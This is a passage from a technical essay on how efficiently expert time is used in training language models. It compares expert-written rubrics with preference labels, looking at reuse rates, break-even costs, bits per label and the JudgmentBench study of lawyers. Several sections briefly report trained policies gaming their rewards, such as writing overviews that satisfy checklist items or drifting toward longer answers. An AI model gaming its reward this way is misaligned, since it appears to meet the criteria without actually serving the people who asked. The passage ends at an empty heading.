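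5. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the pairs that look safe, and repeats the process.

Xu and colleagues report that this method matched the accuracy of a fully human-labeled dataset with 6% to 7% of the human labels. They tested it on two public datasets, one of helpful and harmless conversations and one of summaries. They also report that models trained with DPO on the resulting dataset did better than models trained on the fully human-labeled one. Neither public dataset needed specialists to label it, so the figure may not hold in medicine or law, where a general-purpose model probably makes more mistakes in its first labels.

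A 93% cut in labels saves less than 93% of the hours, because the remaining pairs are the difficult ones. If an average pair takes one minute and a hard one takes five, labeling 7% of the pairs takes 35% of the original time, which still saves about two thirds of the hours. The real saving could be larger or smaller, since Xu and colleagues measured it in labels rather than time.

Skywork AI's method also concentrates on pairs that the current reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. The team finds these pairs in the human-labeled data, then searches the unlabeled pool for up to eight pairs similar to each one. Language models label the new pairs after seeing how people judged similar ones. In a check on the human-labeled data, language models working alone matched the human label on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar examples, they matched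 93% and 84%, while people working without language-model tools matched 81% and 76%. The people who made the original labels had used such tools, which probably favors the assisted methods.

Both methods can miss an error that the language model makes consistently. Suppose it prefers the full 780 mEq whenever a response shows the arithmetic clearly. The reward model would learn the same preference and score those responses well above the cautious ones. RLTHF would then classify the mislabeled pairs as easy, and no doctor would see them. Xu and colleagues do ask people to check some of the easy pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch gross misunderstandings of the task. In a specialist field, it would be sensible to use some of the hours saved to have an expert read a larger random sample of the easy pairs.

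## How often expert work is reused in training

Once a doctor has finished a rubric, the judge can apply it to one response or to hundreds without taking any more of the doctor's time. The reuse rate of a rubric is the number of sampled responses that the judge scores with it:

$$R = G \times E$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses the policy generates each time the prompt comes up, and $E$ is the number of passes, or epochs, over the training prompts. The policy changes between passes, so each pass produces new responses. With 16 responses per prompt and two passes, $R$ is 32, so a rubric that took half an hour to write works out to just under a minute of expert time per scored response.

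### Reuse within a prompt

Only some teams report both the number of responses per prompt and the number of passes through the prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general, medical and financial questions, with 5,000 prompts each in the general and medical sets. They used 16 responses per prompt and two passes, so the judge scored 160,000 responses in each of those two sets, or 32 per rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, used 8 responses and five passes, or 40 responses per rubric. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for keeping a model's answers faithful to an image, uses 12 responses and at most five passes, so each rubric could be used for up to 60 responses. Tian and colleagues used 8 responses and two passes, but they revise their rubrics during training, so any one version may be used for fewer than 16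 responses.

The lowest rate of reuse is in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). A language model wrote all 130,000 of its checklists, which are rubrics. The team sampled two responses per prompt from the starting model, scored both against the checklist and turned each pair into a preference label for DPO. It kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. Each checklist was therefore used to score only two responses, and about 78,000 checklists contributed nothing to training. This matters little when a language model writes the checklists, but if doctors had spent half an hour on each, the unused ones would have taken 39,000 hours of their time.

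| Run | Responses per prompt | Passes | Scored responses per rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V-Rubrics* | 12 | at most 5 | up to 60 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Zhang and colleagues, general and medical sets | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| Tian and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 16, with rubrics that change |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | 2 | 1 round of sampling | 2 |
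| Gunjal and colleagues, HealthBench prompts | 16 | not established | ≈8 or ≈132 on average |

The last row has two values because Gunjal and colleagues report a run of 300 updates with an "effective" batch of 96, which could mean 96 prompts or 96 responses. One set of their experiments used 3,500 HealthBench prompts. If those runs had the same settings and the batch was 96 prompts, training went through the set about eight times and scored 132 responses per rubric. If the batch was 96 responses, each update covered only six prompts, and 300 updates used about half of the rubrics, once each.

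The second reading is probably right. Zhang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, processed 12 items per graphics processor (GPU) before each update, which comes to 96 on the eight GPUs that Gunjal and colleagues used. They trained on a financial set of 1,147 prompts for 320 updates. If the items are responses, the run made 1.7 passes over the set, close to the two passes on their other sets, whereas if they are prompts, it made 27. This assumes that both teams used eight GPUs and counted batches in the same way. If so, roughly 1,700 physician-written rubrics had no effect on the policy. Before paying experts for rubrics, a team should check that its planned run is long enough to use them all.

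For a given training run, the number of times each rubric is reused depends on how many different prompts the team had. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on policies that exploit weaknesses in their rubrics, lists 300 updates with 64 prompts per update and 8 responses per prompt, or 153,600 scored responses. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), training with 32 prompts per update and 8 responses per prompt gave the best results after about 90 updates, or about 23,000 scored responses. If each run used 5,000 rubrics, each rubric would be used to score about 31 responses in the longer run and about 5 in the shorter one.

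These figures show what teams chose to do, mostly with rubrics that cost them little. Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to write their rubrics, so they could have added new prompts as easily as more passes over the same ones. A team that pays experts by the hour has more reason to reuse each rubric as often as it can.

### Reuse across prompts

A rubric written for the bicarbonate question can't be used to grade answers about pneumonia, but generic criteria apply to any prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tested generic criteria alone by having the judge check every response for whether it was correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. The resulting policy did worse than those trained with prompt-specific rubrics, which they attribute to the generic criteria leaving out the requirements and common mistakes that a prompt-specific rubric lists.

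Adding a generic criterion can still be useful. Early in the checklist study, the policy learned to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, which satisfied many checklist items. The team then added one criterion, with the highest possible weight, to the checklists for all 130,000 prompts. It required a response to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a suitable tone. A doctor could similarly write a few general safety criteria to use across medical prompts.

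Preference labels used in DPO are reused the least. Training can go over a labeled pair several times, as the checklist study did with two passes, but the two responses are the same each time. Once the policy strongly favors the better response, further training on the pair changes it little. By then the policy's own answers have also changed, and the label doesn't apply to them.

The same labels can be reused more when they train a reward model, as Zhang and colleagues found on their medical set. For each of the 5,000 prompts, the starting model wrote two responses and GPT-4.1 chose the better one. They trained a reward model on these choices and then ran GRPO with the same settings as before. The reward model scored 160,000 responses, or 32 per label, the same reuse rate as the rubrics in their other runs. But it could have scored responses to other medical prompts without any more labels,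 while every new prompt would have needed its own rubric.

Labels collected for one project can be reused in another through the reward models trained on them. For comparison, the checklist study used two existing reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, to pick the better response to each of its own prompts, which required no new labeling. The policies trained on these choices improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others, so a reward model built for general use may not suit a particular purpose.

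Labeled responses are also less useful for training a policy when a different model wrote them. Zhang and colleagues repeated their reward-model experiment with pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than their policy, and the trained policy was worse than when the pairs came from the starting model. A policy's own responses also become less like the labeled ones as it improves. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard remedy is to collect new human feedback during training, which is slow and expensive.

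Rubrics don't depend on who wrote the responses, so they carry over more easily from one policy to another. The checklist study used one set of checklists to train both a base model and a version already tuned to follow instructions. Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and Rao and Callison-Burch likewise trained on expert-curated rubrics from AdvancedIF, another team's benchmark of complex instructions. Neither team could train on every rubric, because Gunjal and colleagues held back 1,000 prompts as a test and Rao and Callison-Burch held back a fifth of theirs.

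### The break-even point

How many preference labels could experts produce in the time it takes to write a set of rubrics? Let $P$ be the number of prompts, $h$ the hours per rubric, $t$ the hours per label and $a$ the number of people who label each pair. Writing the rubrics takes $Ph$ hours. Labeling $N$ pairs takes $Nat$ hours. The two are equal when

$$N = \frac{Ph}{at}$$

If the 3,500 HealthBench rubrics took 30 minutes each to write, they took 1,750 hours in all. If the policy then produces 16 responses per prompt in a single pass, the judge scores 56,000 responses, which works out to 1.9 minutes of expert time per response. A second pass would halve the expert time per response.

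Lawyers comparing legal work in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, per comparison. If each label takes that long, the same 1,750 hours would cover about 15,000 pairs with one person labeling each, or 5,000 with three. One rubric therefore takes as much expert time as 4.3 single labels, or 1.4 pairs with three labels each.

The ratio of rubric time to labeling time depends on the kind of text, so the table repeats the calculation for two others. The labeling time for short conversations comes from He and colleagues. For research reports, the table compares 12.5 minutes of labeling, the midpoint of the 10 to 15 minutes that Lv and colleagues prescribed, with three hours of correcting a machine-written rubric.

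| Material | Time per rubric | Time per label | People per pair | Pairs per rubric | Pairs for 3,500 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 30 minutes | 57 seconds | 1 | ≈32 | ≈110,500 |
| Worked example | 30 minutes | 419 seconds | 1 | ≈4.3 | ≈15,000 |
| Worked example | 30 minutes | 419 seconds | 3 | ≈1.4 | ≈5,000 |
| Long research reports | 3 hours | 12.5 minutes | 3 | ≈4.8 | ≈16,800 |

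Long texts take more time both to compare and to write rubrics for, so the ratio of rubric-writing time to comparison time for research reports is close to the one in the worked example. The ratio is higher for short conversations, because a comparison takes less than a minute but writing a rubric still requires someone to decide on an answer. If each comparison took 83 seconds, as a usable helpfulness label did, the same time would cover about 76,000 pairs instead of 110,500.

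The formula also works in reverse. A reward model needs roughly the same number of labels however many prompts it later scores, so for a given $N$ the two costs are equal at

$$P = \frac{Nat}{h}$$

prompts. Below that number, writing rubrics takes fewer hours, and above it, labeling does. If a reward model for one medical specialty needed 5,000 single labels at 419 seconds, the break-even would come at about 1,200 half-hour rubrics. If it needed the 100,000 that Skywork AI's researchers recommend for a strong general reward model, the break-even would come at about 23,000. Rubrics are therefore likely to be the cheaper choice for a few thousand prompts in a demanding field. Labels are likely to be cheaper for a product that receives millions of varied questions, provided the reward model is accurate on questions unlike those that people labeled.

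The same number of hours may not produce equal results. The formula assumes that the 15,000 pairs and the 3,500 rubrics are interchangeable, and that the policy learns as much from the sixteenth or thirtieth response scored with a rubric as from the first.

### Exhausted criteria

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all earn the same reward, so the judge's work on that group is wasted. A single criterion can also be exhausted while the rest of the rubric still works, as when all 16 responses to the bicarbonate question recommend about 150 mEq. If each response meets a criterion with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the whole group gets the same verdict is

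$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

A criterion can't distinguish between the responses in a group if they all meet it or all fail it. When responses meet the criterion half the time, the chance of this is under 1% for a group of 8. At 90%, it is 43% for a group of 8 and 19% for a group of 16. At 99%, it is 92% and 85%. Larger groups therefore get more information from a criterion that the policy nearly always meets, but they require more judging. A criterion that only 1% of responses meet is as uninformative as one that 99% meet. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to write rubrics with criteria that a model would fail about half of.

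The paper also gives an example in which a whole rubric fails to separate two responses. The question describes a young girl with pain near the inner corner of the eye, chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. The correct diagnosis is cavernous sinus thrombosis, an infected blood clot behind the eyes. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it, called it an emergency and explained the symptoms. Under the first rubric, which had nine criteria, both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compared the responses and revised the rubric. A new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response had mentioned. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

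To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared the first rubrics' rankings with GPT-4.1's own choices on 1,000 prompts. The rubrics matched those choices on 66.2% of pairs from the weak starting model and 40.3% of pairs from a much stronger model. The second figure is worse than guessing because the researchers counted every tie as an error. Revising the rubrics with four pairs of strong responses raised it to between 48% and 49%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and made the choices, so agreement with a doctor might have been lower.

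A mathematical result in the same paper explains why errors among strong responses are so costly. By the formula that DPO starts from, the trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ again sets the penalty for drift. Suppose that the rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the best tenth of those responses then makes up about 40% of what the trained policy writes. If the reward ranks that tenth wrongly, much of the training goes toward the wrong answers. A rubric's ties are likely to fall in exactly that tenth.

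Near-ties are also a problem because GRPO rescales them. Suppose 15 of 16 responses score 0.90 and the judge wrongly marks the other down to 0.89 on a minor criterion. Its advantage is about −3.9, the same as if it had scored 0. Such judging errors are a small part of the signal while the policy is still making real mistakes, but they may be the main source of score differences once it has mastered most criteria. *SERPO* (2026), another method that trains with rubrics, has the judge give the probability that a response meets each criterion, which makes exact ties rarer but doesn't solve this problem.

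One way to handle exhausted criteria is to drop them. Tian and colleagues compare their method with an adapted version of RLER, which writes one to five new criteria each time a prompt comes up, based on eight current responses. It then deletes any new criterion on which all eight got the same score. Deleting criteria reduces the amount of judging, but it would be risky for a doctor's safety criterion. If training removed the criterion about overcorrection because all eight responses warned of it, nothing would discourage a later policy from leaving the warning out.

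With expert-written rubrics, every revision takes expert time. Ten more minutes per rubric would raise the total in the worked example from 1,750 hours to about 2,300. Developers can limit this time by sending back to experts only the rubrics whose recent groups have all tied.

### What happens over repeated passes

For the small Autorubric run, Rao and Callison-Burch took 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, with an average of 7.44 criteria each, and used 321 for training and 81 for validation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Each of the 50 updates used 32 prompts, with 8 responses per prompt.

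The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 in the fourth and 0.698 in the fifth. On the validation prompts, it rose from 0.756 to a peak of 0.795 after 25 updates, then dropped to 0.629 by update 45. The judge had scored about 20 responses per rubric by the peak, and training on the remaining 20 or so lowered the validation score.

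The model got worse on its training prompts as well as on new ones. This doesn't look like overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training prompts by learning peculiarities that don't help with new ones. Its responses also became less varied, and their average length nearly doubled between the third and fifth passes, from 782 to 1,452 tokens. Less variety makes ties more common, which leaves GRPO with less to learn from. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may also have contributed. It was 50 times the rate that Zhang and colleagues used, although Rao and Callison-Burch updated only a small set of added parameters, a method that usually tolerates higher rates.

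Even the gain at the peak is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints and to measure its gain. When GPT-5.4-mini graded newly sampled responses from the starting and trained models, the improvement shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, which could easily be due to chance. One run with 321 prompts isn't enough to establish how many training passes a rubric can support in general.

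The policy may also have had little left to learn from the rubrics even before training, since a policy that usually gets a perfect score on a prompt gains little from seeing it again. Responses to 21 of the 81 validation prompts had perfect scores before training, and 30 did at the peak.

The longer training runs by Zhang and colleagues, on medical and financial questions, suggest that better rubrics stay useful for longer. They measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of a stronger model, and how the policy scored on benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, such as HealthBench. Both measures peaked early and then fell quickly when GPT-4.1 had written the training rubrics from the prompt alone or revised them after a single comparison. The decline came much later when the rubrics had been revised after comparing several strong and varied responses. The fall in benchmark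 scores matters more here, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the training rubrics and judged the answers in the other measure.

If the same is true of rubrics written by people, a rubric may stay useful for more passes when an expert spends longer on it. Spending 45 minutes instead of 30 would take the same expert time per pass if the rubric stayed useful for three passes instead of two. Nobody appears to have tested this with experts.

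Reusing a rubric probably does less damage than reusing a fixed example answer, because the rubric is applied to new responses on every pass. Tian and colleagues also fine-tuned their model to imitate one target text per prompt, and its error on held-out examples rose between the first and third passes, which they interpreted as overfitting. The safest course with either is to test the policy regularly on prompts kept out of training and to stop when the scores fall.

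### The judge's computing cost

Reuse takes no expert time, but it takes computing. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the policy produced 4 responses per prompt and the judge checked an average of 11 criteria on each, or 44 verdicts per prompt in every pass. Training had to wait for all the verdicts. The team reserved as many GPUs for the judge as for training.

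The checklist study has the most detailed figures. A judge model with 72 billion parameters scored each response 25 times on every checklist item, and the team averaged the scores to reduce noise. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training a policy with DPO took about 3 hours. Using five scores per item cut grading to 40 hours. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained with 25 scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, but their gains were less consistent on a third, which has more difficult and ambiguous requirements.

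In the Autorubric run, Gemini 3 Flash judged about 12,800 responses for roughly $12, or a tenth of a cent each, even though it made a separate call for each criterion. At that rate, judging the 56,000 responses in the worked example would cost about $50, while the rubrics would cost $175,000 at an illustrative $100 per expert hour. A judge 100 times as expensive would add only about 3% to the bill, so a team that has paid experts for rubrics has little reason to economize on the judge.

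The delay is harder to avoid than the expense, and researchers have tried several ways to reduce it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge all the criteria in one reply. Rao and Callison-Burch avoid judging criteria together because one verdict can influence another. *Think-with-Rubrics* trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on the verdicts of a model four times its size, which raised the smaller model's accuracy on 1,500 response pairs from 86.3% to 93.2%. A reward model is faster than any of these because it reads a response once and returns a number.

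*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* uses the policy as its own judge, which shortened each training step by up to 30% on the same number of GPUs. The policy's ability to judge did not decline in preliminary runs. A policy that gets the dose of bicarbonate wrong could still check a response against a criterion that states the right dose. With a vaguer criterion, such as "recommends an appropriate dose", it would accept its own wrong dose.

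## How much information an expert hour yields

A judge can score hundreds of responses with one rubric, and a reward model trained on a fixed set of preference labels can score millions, but neither adds to the information the expert contributed. That information can be measured in bits. The calculation is simple for preference labels but harder for rubrics, because a judge's verdicts describe the responses and only the wording of the criteria comes from the expert.

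### The limit on a single choice

A doctor's preference label carries at most one bit, and mistakes reduce the amount. Suppose that either response was equally likely to be the better one, and that the doctor picks the better one with probability $p$. The label then carries

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. $H(p)$ is the entropy, which measures how much doubt remains about the better response after the doctor has answered. At $p = 1$ no doubt remains, and at $p = 0.5$ the doctor might as well have tossed a coin.

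| How often the expert picks the better response | Bits per label | Labels needed per bit, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 82% | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

An expert who is right three times out of four provides less than a fifth of a bit per label. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% doubles the expert's lead over guessing and roughly quadruples the information. For small leads, each label provides about $0.72(2p-1)^2$ bits. The same squared term determined how many extra labels a team needs to make up for random slips. The 82% row matches the 71% agreement rate among the GDPval experts and the annotators of research reports, so their labels would provide about a third of a bit each.

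The formula assumes that nobody could have predicted the label. If a reward model gives response B a 90% chance of being better, a label from a doctor who is right 82% of the time adds only 0.12 bits instead of 0.32, so it makes sense to send experts the pairs that a model can't rank. But experts also make more mistakes on close pairs, and a label from one who is right only 60% of the time adds 0.03 bits even when the model gives each response a 50% chance. The most useful pairs are therefore hard for the model and easy for the expert, such as two fluent answers to the bicarbonate question that recommend different doses.

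An expert can also answer a richer question about the same material. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of teaching a simple classifier to tell positive words from negative ones. A person could label one word, pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it, or rank four words and mark where the positive ones end. The researchers timed people on each kind of question, then simulated the learning with artificial annotators based on human data. The last column multiplies the time per answer by the number of answers.

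| Question | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Answers to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | ≈95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | ≈51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the last positive one | ≈6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | ≈55 minutes |

Ranking needed the fewest answers, but picking one of four took slightly less time overall. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues chose the questions by expected bits per second, learning took over 57% less time than with labels alone. Words take almost no time to read, but with legal documents, reading takes most of the time, so ranking several at once should take relatively little more time than choosing between two.

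An expert who ranks four pieces of work produces six preference pairs, but the number of pairs overstates how much information the ranking provides. Four pieces can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the ranking carries at most 4.6 bits. If A beats B and B beats C, the pair of A and C adds no information.

### What a rubric can return

Grading a response against a rubric with $K$ criteria produces $K$ yes-or-no verdicts. Together they carry $K$ bits only if half of the responses meet each criterion and the verdicts are independent. If 90% of responses meet each of seven criteria, the seven verdicts on a response carry at most 3.3 bits instead of 7.

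Adding up the weighted verdicts loses more information. The seven criteria for the bicarbonate question allow 128 patterns of verdicts, but the training weights produce only 34 different totals, so the reward can carry at most 5.1 bits. The criteria for using the base deficit formula and for recommending about 150 mEq each have a weight of 1.0. A response that uses the formula but recommends the full 780 mEq can therefore earn the same reward as one that gives the safe dose without the formula.

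In practice, many criteria don't distinguish between responses. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, trained three small policies on medical, scientific and general prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The judge gave every response in a group the same verdict on between 52% and 81% of the criteria.

The researchers also treated each rubric like an exam, using a statistical model from educational testing called item response theory. Each response has an overall quality $z$, and each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which sets how sharply the chance of meeting the criterion rises with quality. The chance is

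$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This one quality value explained 73% to 85% of the information that pairs of criteria shared. When a response met two criteria, it was usually because the response was good in general. Most of the remaining overlap was between criteria with similar wording.

The model also shows which criteria are worth judging. Fisher information measures how well a verdict can reveal a small difference in quality. For criterion $j$ it is

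$$I_j(z) = a_j^2 \, \frac{\phi(u_j)^2}{P_j(1-P_j)}, \qquad u_j = a_j(z-b_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve. The amount is greatest when half of the responses of that quality meet the criterion. It falls to about half of the maximum when 90% meet it and to about a ninth when 99% do.

Yazdani and colleagues used this quantity to choose criteria one at a time for each group of responses, updating the estimated qualities after each round of verdicts. With half of the criteria, their method trained a 4-billion-parameter policy that met about as many criteria as a policy trained by ordinary GRPO with all of them. Their method did about 1.2 percentage points better when it used all the criteria, while ordinary GRPO did 2.3 points worse when it used a random half. Much of a rubric is therefore redundant for any one group, but an expert could not simply write half as many criteria,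 because the useful ones depend on what the policy currently gets wrong.

Recovering the information that the weighted sum discards did not reliably help. The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points on the 4-billion-parameter policy, but on the other two policies it was 0.2 points worse and 0.1 points better. Each condition had a single training run, so the two smaller differences could easily be noise.

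*GenRubric* (2026), a method for generating rubrics, records which of the sampled responses meet each criterion and treats two criteria with identical records as redundant. By this test, the criteria for the correct dose, the reason for partial correction and the warning about overcorrection are redundant for responses A and B, because B meets all three and A meets none. Three other criteria don't separate the responses, and the last favors A, so the seven criteria give only two different comparisons.

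With 16 responses, the three criteria would probably not all get the same scores, since some responses would give the dose without the warning. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) uses a test based on meaning instead, under which a criterion is redundant if removing it would change how the points are allocated but not what the rubric evaluates. By that test, the doctor should keep the criterion about the overcorrection warning.

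### Why reuse does not add expert knowledge

If the judge applies the seven statements in the bicarbonate rubric to 32 responses, it produces 224 verdicts, all based on those same statements. Processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source, a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. If the judge has only the rubric, its verdicts can't contain more information about the doctor's standard than the rubric does, however many responses it scores. If the doctor wanted a repeat blood test but forgot to require one, more scoring won't reveal the omission.

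The judge might detect that a response has misread the blood values even if the criterion is only that the response "uses the values accurately". But what the judge learned in training may conflict with the doctor's knowledge. In experiments by Yazdani and colleagues, GPT-5.5's repeated verdicts differed from the majority only 1.3% of the time, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake.

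Reuse is still valuable because it shows how each new response measures up to the doctor's standard, even after the policy has changed.

One criterion can also contain more than one bit of expert knowledge. Suppose a judge with no medical knowledge considers 16 doses equally likely, from 50 to 800 mEq in steps of 50. A criterion that names 150 mEq as the right dose provides four bits. Finding the same dose through preference labeling would take at least four labels from a doctor who never erred, or at least 13 from one who was right 82% of the time. But if the judge could already identify the right dose, the criterion would add nothing. Experts who write rubrics should therefore spend the most time on points that language models get wrong.

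This calculation favors rubrics because the doctor can state the dose in a few words. The result would be different for a quality that an expert recognizes but can't describe, such as whether a legal argument will persuade a judge in court. The number of bits in a rubric also depends on how much information the judge model is assumed to have already, so no single figure applies.

### Choosing is often more accurate than scoring

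Scores seem to contain more information than choices, since you can rank two items from their scores but can't recover the scores from the ranking. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments, each with 100 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some participants estimated a number for every item, such as the distance between two cities, while others saw two items together and chose the larger. The researchers then converted the estimates into choices and compared their errors with those of the direct choices.

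In all seven experiments, people made fewer errors and took less time when they chose between two items directly than when their choices were derived from separate estimates. For distances between cities, 17% of direct choices were wrong, compared with 46% of derived ones, and the median time was 84 seconds instead of 305. The gap was smaller for advertising taglines, where 29% of direct choices and 31% of derived ones disagreed with those of other participants. By the data processing inequality, converting a person's scores into a choice can't add information. But people don't compare two items by first scoring each one, so a direct choice can contain information that the scores lack.

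A choice is also a coarser measurement than a score, so comparisons can have fewer errors and still give worse estimates. Shah and colleagues prove that, as answers accumulate, the estimation error of both methods shrinks at the same rate. Comparisons are therefore better whenever their noise is low enough relative to that of scores. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) likewise finds that the better method depends on the noise in each and the range of item quality, not on the number of items or answers.

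The theory doesn't establish how low the noise must be in practice, because the 2014 paper's upper and lower bounds on the error of comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. The paper recommends trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. Its participants were members of the public estimating single quantities, which is much simpler than judging professional work against a rubric.

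### Lawyers scoring and comparing legal work

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues ran the comparison with 51 lawyers who had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the other 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI. The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection by the legal AI company Harvey, and included revising an indemnification clause and outlining a reply brief in support of a motion to dismiss. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria and an average of 13.

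Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents that the lawyers judged. Its instructions asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level for every task. For each task, a lawyer saw one version from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

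The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the order that the instructions were meant to create. A rank correlation of 1 means the pooled judgments put the three levels in exactly the intended order, and −1 means they reversed it. The win rate, which measures individual judgments, is the share of pairs in which the higher-level document won, with tied rubric scores counting as half.

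| Measure | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation per task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation makes preferences look almost perfect because it pools many labels. An average of 17 lawyers judged each comparison between two levels of a task. If each lawyer were independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. The actual pooled preferences ranked good work above intermediate in 93% of tasks, excellent above good in 83%, and excellent above intermediate in 97%. A team that can collect only one label per pair should plan around the win rate.

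Pooling did not help rubric scores the way it helped preferences, although each level had about as many scores as preferences. More scoring brings the averages closer to what the rubric measures, but if the criteria don't reward the intended differences, the averages converge on the wrong order, as the data processing inequality would suggest.

The preference win rate gives a rough yield per hour. At 66.9%, each label carries 0.08 bits. At 1.92 minutes each, a lawyer could complete 31 in an hour, for about 2.6 bits. This is the writer's own arithmetic, not a result from the study, and it rests on several doubtful assumptions:

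- The intended order is the true order of quality.
- Every label is independent, although each lawyer's three preferences covered the same three documents.
- Median times describe a working hour. The lawyers spent 242 hours on about 3,000 judgments, or 4.8 minutes each on average, while the midpoint of the two medians is 3.3 minutes. At average speed, the yield would probably be closer to 2 bits.

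A similar calculation for rubrics would be misleading. The 4.73 minutes is the time a lawyer took to apply a finished rubric by hand, a task that a judge model does during training. The study didn't measure the hours needed to write the rubrics, which is the main use of expert time in that approach.

#### How much of the preference advantage came from length

Better documents were also longer. Always picking the longer document would have recovered the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers were clearly not judging by length alone. To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, keeping the excellent document the same but replacing the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's win rate dropped from 70.3% to 43.7%.

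The researchers split the original advantage using a simple model in which length helps the longer document by the same amount in both rounds. If $Q$ is the advantage from other differences and $L$ the advantage from length, then

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

which gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$ percentage points. About 66% of the original advantage was therefore associated with length. With length balanced, the win rate would be 57.0%, which works out to 0.014 bits per label, or 0.4 bits an hour at the same speed. The confidence interval is wide, and the share of the advantage left after removing length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

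That reduction may be too severe. A longer legal document can cover more exceptions, so some of the preference for length may be a preference for better work. The rewritten documents may also have changed in other ways when the model aimed for a higher word count. Still, length predicts the intended order so well that training a reward model or running DPO on these labels could easily lead to longer answers.

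The short times may also reflect skimming. In half of the pairs, one document was at least about 600 words longer than the other. Reading those extra words at 240 words a minute takes two and a half minutes, longer than the median comparison. Each document appeared in two comparisons, so a lawyer had to read it only once, but many probably didn't read every document in full. The slower half of the preference work matched the intended order 70.8% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the faster half.

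#### Why the rubrics recovered so little

When lawyers compared two documents on a single criterion, they gave both the same points about three-quarters of the time. When the points differed, the document from the higher level got more only 53% to 57% of the time. A criterion that rewards a particular clause or argument will produce a tie if every version includes it.

The researchers examined 84 criteria from five rubrics and found that 80% matched at least one of the six intended qualities, mostly completeness. The rubrics probably gave little credit for deeper analysis or better judgment about points that every document covered. Removing the penalties for mistakes and irrelevant material made little difference to the lawyers' results, and their scores were not bunched at the top of the scale.

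A different set of rubrics might have done better, because the experts wrote these criteria to assess legal work in general, not to detect the differences that Claude's instructions created. If some "intermediate" documents were as useful to a client as the "excellent" ones, equal scores were correct. The most experienced lawyers' choices give some reason to doubt the intended order. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher-level document only 55.7% of the time, against 74.6% for the three with three years or less. With so few lawyers, the gap may be due to chance, but the bits in this experiment measure agreement with the intended order as much as they measure legal expertise.

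#### The same pattern with AI judges

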